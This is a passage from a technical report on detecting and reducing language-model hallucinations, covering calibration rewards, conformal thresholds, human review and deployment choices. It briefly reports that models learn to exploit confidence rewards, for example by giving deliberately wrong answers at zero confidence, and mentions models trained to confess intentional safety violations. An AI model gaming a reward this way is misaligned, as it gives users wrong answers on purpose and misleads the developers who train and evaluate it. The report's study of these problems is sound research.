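This is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right. Suppose that, given the model's information, there is a 60% chance that Afonso II's mother was Dulce and a 30% chance that she was Urraca. On average, answering "Dulce" with 60% confidence scores 0.36, "Dulce" with 90% scores 0.27, and "Urraca" with 30% scores 0.09.

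Some proper scoring rules fail in this role. The logarithmic score changes the reward to $c+c\ln q+(1-c)\ln(1-q)$. A model can then earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average. Deliberate errors therefore earn more on average than honest attempts unless the chance of being right exceeds about 65%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models learn to exploit confidence rewards on practical datasets.

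The theorem about RLCR holds only at the optimum of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists four reasons why the trained model may be badly calibrated: limited data, imperfect optimisation, limited model capacity and new kinds of questions. The sizes of these effects are unknown, so the theorem gives no error bound for a deployed model. It also doesn't guarantee good discrimination between correct and incorrect answers, since a model that gives every answer the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated.

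Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require combining two passages, after removing one or both of the passages from many prompts. They compared RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong training:

| | Ordinary training | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
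| Calibration error, six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the task it was trained on, with little loss of accuracy. On other datasets the error was still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. The AUROC of its stated confidence was only 0.69 on the training task and 0.68 on the other datasets, so a strict confidence threshold would still discard many right answers.

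### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can also increase hallucination. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trained a model on facts it had already learned and facts that were new to it. Accuracy on held-out questions rose to 93% as the model learned the format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only previously learned facts, so the new facts caused the drop.

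Training a model on new facts can make it hallucinate. One possible reason, according to research cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that the names in newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. The 2025 study reduced the problem by adding a small number of known facts late in training. A company that wants a model to use its new leave policy would usually do better to put the policy in the prompt, where the company can also update it without retraining the model.

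### Knowing more and abstaining more

A lower error rate can come from more right answers or from more abstentions. Developers can separate the two by reporting the shares of right, wrong and abstained responses. Without retrieved documents, TruthRL cut Llama's errors by 33 percentage points while its right answers fell by 1 point, so the whole gain came from abstaining. With documents in the prompt, errors fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, so the model also made better use of the documents. Training that graded responses only as right or wrong, without documents, raised right answers by 5 points and wrong answers by 10 because the model stopped abstaining.

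The SimpleQA improvement from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini also came from abstaining, since the newer model gave slightly fewer right answers. However, Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models learning more facts rather than getting better at recognising what they don't know.

Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess to misbehaviour. The models learned to admit intentional safety violations, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't report an error it has no internal sign of. This is plausible for falsehoods a model has firmly learned. But probes detect signs of many other hallucinations in a model's activations, so the lack of an internal sign is probably not the whole explanation.

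### Who can train, and what a separate selector can do

Model owners and teams with open weights can use all these methods. Fewer customers of proprietary models can train those models now that OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning.

A team can also train a second model to decide which answers to release. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 14B, using a single-GPU machine. Their second model takes a question and a proposed answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. They trained it on 8,000 of Qwen's answers, which a program had marked right or wrong, and calibrated its scores on 500 more questions.

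The table averages results for targets of 0.65 and 0.85 on trivia and Google search questions. The P(True) filter uses the probability Qwen assigns to its answer being true, recalibrated on the same 500 questions.

| Method | Answer rate, trivia | Wrong share of answers, trivia | Answer rate, Google | Wrong share of answers, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
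| Best reinforcement variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

The selector answered more trivia questions than the filter with fewer errors, and it met both targets, but it missed both on Google questions, which it was not trained on. The grading program rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true error rates are somewhat lower. Results for reinforcement learning varied too much between runs to show which reward design was best.

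Each selector took about 40 minutes to train, compared with two hours for each reinforcement run. The selector needs only text from the answering model, so a team could train one on a proprietary model's answers. Terven and colleagues tested selectors only on Qwen's answers, so their accuracy on a stronger model's errors is unknown.

### Asking for abstention in the prompt

Anyone can put the confidence-target rule in a prompt by stating the target, the penalty for a mistake and the option of answering "I don't know". In Terven and colleagues' test, such a prompt had a small effect. Qwen gave a usable answer to 89% of trivia questions when asked for its best short answer, and to 79% when given the target and penalty. Only 57% of its answers under the rule were right, below even the lower target of 65%. On the Google questions, the answer rate fell from 70% to 57%, and three out of four answers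 were still wrong.

Simpler requests can fail too. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Asking a model to reason about its uncertainty also helps less than training. When Damani and colleagues added this request to the ordinarily trained model's prompt, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on the training task and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other tasks. The model trained with RLCR had errors of 0.09 and 0.26, even without the extra reasoning.

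Current flagship models may follow a stated target better than these smaller open-weight models. A developer can test this by asking the same labelled questions with targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and recording the answer rate and accuracy at each. If the accuracy of the answers given barely rises with the target, the prompt is not making the model abstain selectively, and the developer needs a separate scorer to decide which answers to release.

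## Labelled data and human reviewers

To find out whether a prompt makes a model abstain selectively, a developer needs answers that people have marked right or wrong. Setting a threshold for a scorer takes labelled answers too. Methods differ in how much human work they need and who can do it:

| Method | What people supply | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from repeated answers or stated confidence | Nothing, until someone sets a threshold | None |
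| Conformal threshold | Labelled answers from the application | 100 in the security-planning test, 3,200 in the Gemini Pro test |
| Trained detector or selector | Labelled answers for training | 2,000 for some probes, about 60,000 for HALT |
| Source checking | A collection that someone keeps complete and current | Continuous upkeep |
| Formal rules | Review by people who know the policy | Several hours for one refund policy |
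| Human review | Reading time for as long as the system runs | 1,400 of 10,000 answers in the example below |

Most probes of a model's internal states learn from right-or-wrong labels, although *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) lists monitoring these states as a method that needs no labelled truth. That description is correct for semantic entropy probes, which learn from the model's own repeated answers.

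Training a detector requires examples of both right and wrong answers, and an accurate model produces few wrong ones. If 8% of its answers are wrong, a team has to label about 12,500 answers to find 1,000 errors.

### How many calibration labels are enough

The conformal threshold is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ calibration values, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, so a tolerated error rate of $\alpha$ requires $n\ge(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ labelled answers. With the minimum number, such as 9 answers for a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the largest calibration value, so one unusual answer can change it considerably.

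More labels don't change the guaranteed average, but they bring the error rate from any one calibration set closer to it. Suppose the labelled answers and future answers are independent draws from the same source, and no two values tie. Replace each calibration value with the share of future answers that have a lower value. These shares behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model and scorer. The $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits this result to Vladimir Vovk. In terms of the true error rate $\varepsilon$, it reads

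$$\varepsilon\sim\text{Beta}(l,\;n+1-l),\qquad l=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The standard deviation is about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)}$, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). For a tolerance of 10%, this gives:

| Calibration answers | Standard deviation | True error rate for the middle 95% of calibration sets | Chance that it exceeds 12% |
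|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 1% to 26% | 32% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5% to 16% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 8% to 12% | 2% |

*A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 labelled examples for most purposes. A designer with fewer can compensate by setting a stricter threshold. To keep the true error rate at or below 10% for 95% of calibration sets, the designer has to aim for an average error rate of about 5% with 100 examples, or 8.5% with 1,000. A stricter threshold withholds more correct answers, so more labels let the system give more correct answers as well as reducing risk.

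These numbers are for a single threshold. A designer who wants separate thresholds for eight topics, each with a spread of about 1 point, needs 8,000 labelled answers.

### Wrong labels

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that if some calibration labels are wrong, the conformal bound holds for the labels rather than for the truth.

Random labelling mistakes tend to make a filter too strict. If a labeller marks a true claim that scored 0.98 as false, the filter treats 0.98 as a score that false claims can reach. A few such mistakes push the threshold above the scores of nearly all claims. Labellers also mark some false claims as true, but most high-scoring claims are true, so random mistakes among them mostly mark true claims as false.

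Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect their filter for image descriptions by flipping calibration labels at random. With clean labels, 5.4% of the claims the filter kept were false on average, and 25% of descriptions were left empty. With 15% of the labels flipped, fewer than 0.1% of the kept claims were false, but 77% of descriptions were empty. *SCOPE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that accepts a model's choice between two answers only when its confidence is high enough. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rate stayed below the 10% target, but in many settings the system accepted almost nothing.

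Labellers who overlook convincing errors cause the opposite problem, which random label flips don't reproduce. Suppose a designer calibrates an abstention rule so that, according to the labels, the model answers 10% of all questions wrongly. If the labellers recognise only 70% of the wrong answers that the rule releases, the true figure is 10/0.7, or about 14%. The designer won't notice, because a test set labelled by the same people will also show 10%.

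In the tests of conformal filtering with supplied sources, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 nano label the claims and checked its labels against human ones. Such checks matter because a model judge that has learned the same falsehoods as the answering model would approve that model's most confident errors, which also pass the filter.

### Correcting a model judge with human labels

A designer who knows how the labels go wrong can correct for the errors. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a method by Penso and colleagues that assumes each label has a known chance of being replaced by a random one. The method then finds the threshold that gives the desired error rate on the true labels. A model judge's mistakes rarely fit this assumption, because they cluster on particular topics and kinds of claim.

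A small random sample of human labels can correct the judge without any assumption about its mistakes. Let $\hat y$ be 1 if the judge marks an answer wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be the human label. With $N$ machine-labelled answers and $n$ that also have human labels, the corrected estimate of the error rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\hat y_j).$$

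The first term is the judge's estimate, and the second is its average error on the human-labelled sample. This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023.

Suppose the judge marks 6% of 10,000 answers wrong. People then label a random sample of 500 of these answers and find 45 errors. The judge found 30 in the same sample, 24 of which people also marked wrong. The judge's rate is too low by 15/500, or 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 9%. Its margin of error is about 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 points for the 500 human labels alone. The judge's 10,000 labels add as much precision as about 230 more human labels would.

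The gain is modest here because the judge and the human reviewers disagree on 27 of the 500 answers. A better judge would increase the gain. A very poor one could make the estimate less precise than human labels alone, though it would still be correct on average. A designer can use this formula to estimate the error rate at each candidate threshold, but must add a confidence margin because the ordinary conformal proof doesn't cover corrected labels.

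### The reviewers' workload

Labelling for calibration can stop once the threshold is set, at least until the model changes, whereas human review of live answers continues for as long as the system is in use. The value of that review depends on how common errors are.

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 800 (8%) are wrong. A detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Reviewers then receive 1,400 answers, 480 wrong and 920 right, so about one flag in three is a real error. The other 320 errors remain among the 8,600 unflagged answers, an error rate of 3.7%.

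If the model improves but the detector stays the same, the number of flags hardly falls:

| Answers that are wrong | Flagged answers | Real errors among them | Share of flags that are right | Errors among unflagged answers | Review time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 10.0% | 8 minutes |
| 8% | 1,400 | 480 | 34% | 3.7% | 13 minutes |
| 2% | 1,100 | 120 | 11% | 0.9% | 41 minutes |
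| 0.5% | 1,025 | 30 | 3% | 0.2% | 2.6 hours |

The last column assumes 4.5 minutes per answer, the average time clinicians took to edit an AI-drafted note in a simulation cited by *For the record*, a review of automated clinical notes. At an error rate of 0.5%, reviewers read 34 flagged answers for every error they find. The team could raise the detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more errors.

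Unflagged errors go unnoticed unless reviewers also read a random sample of unflagged answers. At an error rate of 3.7%, a sample of 300 would contain about 11 errors. Recalibration also requires such a sample, because flagged answers alone do not represent all traffic.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The table assumes that reviewers notice every error. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* According to a summary by epocrates, they submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

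If reviewers in the earlier example missed two thirds of the flagged errors, they would fix only 160 of the 480. Users would then receive 640 wrong answers out of 10,000, compared with 800 without review. Reviewers who know that a detector has flagged an answer may be more careful than these physicians, who had no such warning.

Training and experience do not fully protect reviewers from a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. When three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, their diagnostic scores were 14 points lower than with unaltered recommendations.

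*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The system was simulated and involved no language model. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

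Human review can also work well. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking a transcript is probably easier than checking a diagnosis, because the reviewer can compare it with what was said. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

Careful review can also take up the time the model was supposed to save. Researchers quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves.

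### Showing sources, explanations and confidence

Links to sources can help people reject wrong answers, while explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictional model:

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
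|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The study used questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot, so agreement with wrong answers was unusually high. Providing sources reduced that agreement by 10 points, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the sources. Participants also agreed less often with wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves (70%, against 83% for consistent explanations).

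Reviewers may accept fewer wrong answers when an explanation argues both for and against the answer instead of only defending it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge answers to science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve. Their figures imply that an explanation defending the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75% and of wrong ones from 53% to 58%. With arguments on both sides, participants accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. Each version had only 25 participants, so the differences for wrong answers could be due to chance.

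Confidence labels influence how accurate people think an answer is, even when the labels are uninformative. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each. Some versions had a confidence label, which the researchers set to "high" or "low" regardless of whether the answer was right. A "high" label raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5, and people rated correct answers higher than incorrect ones by the same amount. In interviews, some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate.

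More detailed uncertainty signals can increase people's reliance on a model. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on half of them. Highlighting uncertain words made participants agree with the model more often. Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. Neither display reliably improved accuracy.

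A warning specific to each case worked better in a trial with 72 physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, all participants could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light signal based on the average rating of three other language models. This group's diagnostic scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which cue helped, but both work with a proprietary model because they need only its text.

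### Deciding which answers need a person

Flagging every answer below a fixed threshold ignores the cost of a review and how much it helps. Learning to defer is an approach that sends each case to whoever can handle it at the lowest expected cost. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) writes the best possible rule as

$$r^*(x)\in\arg\min_j\;\mathbb{E}[c_j\mid x],$$

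where $x$ is the case and $c_j$ is the cost of choosing option $j$, such as releasing the model's answer or asking a particular expert.

Suppose a review costs \$4, a wrong answer that reaches a user costs \$50, and reviewers miss a share $m$ of errors. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being wrong, releasing it costs $50q$ on average and reviewing it costs $4+50mq$. Review is cheaper when

$$q>\frac{4}{50(1-m)}.$$

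With perfect reviewers, the system should defer any answer with more than an 8% chance of being wrong. If reviewers miss two thirds of errors, the cut-off rises to 24%, because a review is then only a third as likely to catch an error. If reviewers can't handle every case above the cut-off, the system should send them those with the highest $q(1-m)$, the chance that the answer is wrong and the reviewer catches the error. This may put a possible dosage error that reviewers nearly always catch ahead of a more likely error that they nearly always miss.

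The expected costs are unknown, so the program that assigns the cases, called a router, has to learn the rule from past cases. The cost jumps whenever a decision changes, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so developers minimise a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer* proves that as the average surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the cost of the resulting decisions approaches the lowest possible cost. This guarantee assumes ideal training, so it doesn't bound the error rate of a router trained on a few thousand examples.

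The theorem also assumes the router can use any scoring function, but a real router is restricted to a limited set of them. According to *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026), Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that training with earlier losses of this kind could fail to find a good linear classifier and deferral rule, even when an error-free pair existed. Newer losses avoid this failure, including those in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), which covers deferral to several experts.

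To train such a router, a team needs cases with known correct answers and a record of what its reviewers decided on them. Those records can become outdated once the router is in use, because reviewers then see mostly hard cases instead of a mixture of easy and hard ones, and may miss more errors. A conformal bound on the answers released automatically doesn't cover the answers that reviewers approve, so the team has to measure the error rate of approved answers separately, for example by having a second expert recheck a random sample.

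## Choosing methods for a deployment

Most deployments need more than one method. The table compares the main families of methods for a customer choosing today. "Flagships" here means models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which customers should expect to return only text.

| Method | Access needed | Usable on proprietary flagships | Guarantee and main assumption | Labels | Human work | Added cost and delay | Typical failure |
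|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | Text | Yes | None | Only to set a threshold | Little | About 10 extra calls | Misses errors the model repeats |
| Stated confidence | Text | Yes | None | Only to set a threshold | Little | Almost none | Few distinct values, often too high |
| Token probabilities | Log-probabilities | Rarely, except through an open-weight model that scores the text | None | Few for a threshold, about 60,000 for HALT | Little | Almost none | Provider stops returning them |
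| Retrieval and source checking | Text | Yes | None | Only to set a threshold | Keeping the sources current | From about 10 ms to 8 s per check | Outdated source, false alarms |
| Conformal threshold | Whatever the scorer needs | Yes | Average error bound, if labelled cases resemble live ones | 100 to 1,000 or more | Labelling, again after each change | None beyond the scorer | Withholds too much |
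| Formal rules | Text | Yes | Conclusion follows from the rules, if the translation is right | None | Writing and reviewing rules | 5–15 s per check | Approves few correct answers |
| Activation probe | Weights | Only through an open-weight observer | None | 2,000–25,000 | Labelling | Under 1 ms, or 60–198 ms with an observer | New kinds of questions |
| Training to abstain | Weights or fine-tuning | No, for most customers | Holds only at the optimum of training | Thousands of questions with known answers | Preparing data | Hours of training, then none | Still guesses on rare facts |
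| Human review | Text | Yes | None | None | Minutes per answer, indefinitely | Wages and waiting time | Reviewers miss errors |

Conformal thresholds and formal rules both work on text alone, so a customer can get a guarantee without access to the model's weights. But that customer can't use some of the better scorers or control when the model changes.

### Six questions to ask in order

1. What counts as an error, and what does it cost? A wrong drug dose and a wrong ward name should not share a threshold. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, prices a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly wage. It prices a missed error as the revenue lost when customers leave.
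2. Is there a trusted source or a written rule to check against? If so, the team should start there, because such checks can catch errors that the model makes with full confidence. Without either, uncertainty signals have to do most of the work.
3. What access is available, and will it last? If the provider may withdraw log-probabilities, text-only methods are the safer choice.
4. Is an average bound enough? If some groups of cases matter more than others, the team has to name them in advance and label a calibration set for each. If even one error is unacceptable, no average bound will do, and neither will a single tired reviewer.
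5. Do the labelled cases resemble live traffic? *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) warns against calibrating on hand-picked difficult questions. A pilot in which people check every answer gives a better sample. The team should also compare candidate detectors on that sample, since Belikova and Rykov showed that scores from different benchmarks don't compare. Yona and colleagues recommend asking which detector preserves more right answers at the same error rate.
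6. What happens when the system abstains? The question needs somewhere to go, such as a colleague, a list of search results or a staffed queue. If nobody picks it up, abstaining may cost as much as a mistake.

### The cost of answering, abstaining or asking a reviewer

Suppose a wrong answer costs \$50, a review costs \$4 and an abstention costs \$10, because the user has to phone someone. Reviewers miss a third of errors and correct the rest. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being wrong, the expected costs are

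$$\text{answer: } 50q,\qquad \text{review: } 4+\tfrac{50}{3}q,\qquad \text{abstain: } 10.$$

| Chance of error | Answer | Review | Abstain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | \$2.50 | \$4.83 | \$10 | Answer |
| 20% | \$10.00 | \$7.33 | \$10 | Review |
| 50% | \$25.00 | \$12.33 | \$10 | Abstain |

The system should answer when the chance of error is below 12%, ask a reviewer when it is between 12% and 36%, and abstain when it is above 36%. If reviewers miss two thirds of errors, as the physicians who checked AI-drafted replies did, review is never the best option, and the system should answer below 20% and abstain above it.

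A team could also have the model hedge its answers, which Yona and colleagues favour. Whether hedging works better than abstaining depends on what users do with hedged answers, so the team would have to measure that.

These cut-offs require a calibrated estimate of $q$. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) assigned a cost of 0 to sending an IT support ticket to the right team, 1 to having a person sort it, and 5 to sending it to the wrong team. In theory, software should then act alone only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. For a simple classifier based on word frequencies, the threshold that minimised cost on labelled tickets was 0.60 rather than 0.80, probably because the classifier's scores were not calibrated. On 9,567 new tickets, this threshold cut the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472 and the share of misrouted tickets from 15.3% to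 3.5%. People therefore sorted about 30% of the tickets.

The same calculation can show that a model isn't ready to deploy. Gupta also prompted four older language models, each in two ways, without defining the ticket categories. The best got 48% of tickets right. Seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt sent every ticket to a person when used with recalibrated confidence and the 80% cut-off.

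Software outside the model should apply the accuracy cut-off for escalating to a person. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), models were given a prediction's likely accuracy and chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when the stated accuracy was about 53%; for GPT-5-nano, the figure was about 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of cost-minimising decisions from 65% to 87%. One line of code comparing the stated accuracy with the cut-off would have made the cost-minimising decision every time.

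### A proprietary model that summarizes hospital records

A hospital wants a flagship model to write discharge summaries. An error such as an invented allergy could injure a patient, but the hospital can check each summary against the patient's record. Repeated sampling is a poor fit because two good summaries can include different facts.

The hospital should use a small entailment model to score every statement against the record, and send statements with intermediate scores to a larger judge model. Drug names, doses and allergies are usually in structured fields, where an exact comparison is more reliable than either model.

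A conformal filter normally deletes low-scoring statements, but a missing diagnosis can do as much harm as an invented one. The software should instead highlight these statements, next to the relevant passage of the record, for the doctor who signs the summary. The filter's bound still applies, so with a tolerance of 5%, on average at most 5% of summaries contain an unsupported statement that isn't highlighted. But if the threshold highlights half the text, doctors will soon ignore the highlighting, so the hospital has to measure the highlighted share before launch.

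The tolerance should apply to whole summaries rather than individual statements. If a summary contains 25 statements and each independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, the summary has a 22% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

Clinicians would need to label summaries drawn at random from every ward. Labeling 1,000 summaries at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. A hospital that has time to label only 200 should aim for a lower average error rate to allow for the greater uncertainty of a smaller sample. Medication statements should have their own threshold.

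None of these checks finds omissions. A separate program should check the summary for the allergies, current drugs and diagnoses in the structured fields and report any that are missing.

### An open-weight model for a company's internal questions

An engineering company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, and employees ask it about anything from travel rules to unfamiliar software. A wrong answer wastes about 30 minutes. If the model abstains, the employee has to ask a colleague, which takes 5 minutes. Answering is therefore worthwhile when the chance of error is below 5/30, or 17%, so the confidence target is 83%.

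If a company document covers the question, the system should retrieve it and check the answer against it. For other questions, the team has access to the weights, so it can combine a correctness probe with repeated answers, which usually did better than either signal alone. If too many errors remain, the team can also train the model to abstain. To match the consequences of each outcome, the reward would be 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −5 for a wrong answer.

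The team should do any such training before fitting the probe and setting the threshold. Questions with and without a supporting document need separate thresholds.

A formal bound is optional when a mistake wastes only half an hour. The larger risk is that the system will abstain on most questions about obscure subjects, where probes have been poor at telling correct answers from hallucinations. Adding documents on the subjects employees ask about would probably help more than further tuning.

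### A proprietary agent that applies benefit rules

A public agency wants an agent to process housing-benefit applications in 20 steps. The agent reads the application, looks up records, extracts facts such as income and household size, applies the rules, calculates the amount and drafts a decision. If errors at different steps are independent and any one of them spoils the case, even a low error rate per step adds up:

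| Steps | 1% error per step | 2% error per step | 5% error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 92% |

Real errors are seldom independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate this with two steps that each succeed half the time, depending on one coin toss. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. If both steps succeed on heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is 0%. Perfectly calibrated confidence at each step therefore doesn't give a calibrated confidence for the whole case. The correct product uses conditional probabilities:

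$$P(\text{all }K\text{ steps right})=\prod_{t=1}^{K}P(\text{step }t\text{ right}\mid\text{all earlier steps right}).$$

If each of 20 steps has a 2% error rate, the share of cases with at least one error can range from 2%, if all the errors fall in the same cases, to 40%, if no case has more than one. Lin and colleagues found that errors clustered in simulated household tasks, so multiplying the separate success rates underestimated the agents' reliability. An agent that notices and retries a failed step can also do better than the table suggests.

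The best way to reduce these errors is to give the model fewer steps. A program can apply reviewed rules and calculate the amount, leaving the model to extract, say, six facts. If each fact has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 11% of cases would contain an error, instead of 33%. If the model must also quote the document behind each fact, and a checker catches four out of five wrong facts, the share falls to about 2.4%.

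The agency could put a bound on each remaining step and add the tolerances, which is valid however the errors depend on one another. But Li (2026) points out in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* that this makes each step very cautious. Split equally, a 10% tolerance over three steps allows 3.3% per step, and a 5% tolerance over 20 steps allows 0.25%. A conformal threshold at 0.25% needs at least 399 labelled cases per step.

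Setting one threshold for whole cases is simpler. The agency runs the agent on 999 past cases whose correct decisions caseworkers have verified, and scores each case by its least certain fact. It then picks the loosest threshold that would release at most 19 wrong decisions. Wrong automatic decisions will then make up on average at most (19+1)/1,000, or 2%, of all cases, by the conformal abstention rule. The scores should come from the source checker rather than the agent, because agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone in Lin and colleagues' tests.

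Cases below the threshold go to a caseworker. Every refusal should too, because a wrongly refused applicant may lose a home. The agent should not send letters or payments until the whole case has passed.

### Which combinations keep a guarantee

A conformal bound applies to the exact system that produced the calibration answers. Some later changes are harmless, and others invalidate it:

| Change after calibration | Effect on the bound |
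|---|---|
| Adding a check that can only withhold more answers | Still holds for wrong answers as a share of all questions |
| Releasing an answer if either of two calibrated checks passes it | Weakens to the sum of the two tolerances |
| Rewriting the text after filtering | Does not cover the new text |
| Asking again until an answer passes | Covers each attempt, not the series |
| Replacing the model, prompt, documents or scorer | Fails until the team recalibrates |
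| Changing the temperature or numerical precision | Fails unless the threshold allows for every setting used |

A formal rule checker can block answers that pass a conformal threshold, and the conformal bound still holds. The proof of that bound applies to any system that stays fixed from calibration onward, so a team that wants to rewrite or retry answers should add those steps first and label the final output for calibration.

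The bound holds for any scorer, but the threshold has to be recalibrated when the scorer changes, even if the new scorer is better. If false claims rarely scored above 0.70 with the old scorer but often score 0.90 with the new one, a threshold of 0.70 will release many of them. Hammar and colleagues also allow a different consistency score in their security planner, but the threshold has to come from that score's calibration values.

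Replacing the model can push the error rate above its target if the system isn't recalibrated. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a retrieval system with a 10% error target switched from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 0.5 billion. Recalibrating after the switch kept the error rate at 9.9%, while reusing the old model's scores raised it to 16.4%.

A coverage guarantee can fail if the same model runs with different settings from those used for calibration. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated answer sets for eight small open-weight models on hard multiple-choice questions. The sets were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and they did when the settings matched. When the models ran at low precision and a temperature of 0.5 but the threshold came from other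 settings, the average fell to 64%, and to 51% with the worst mismatches. The effect was much smaller on some other tasks.

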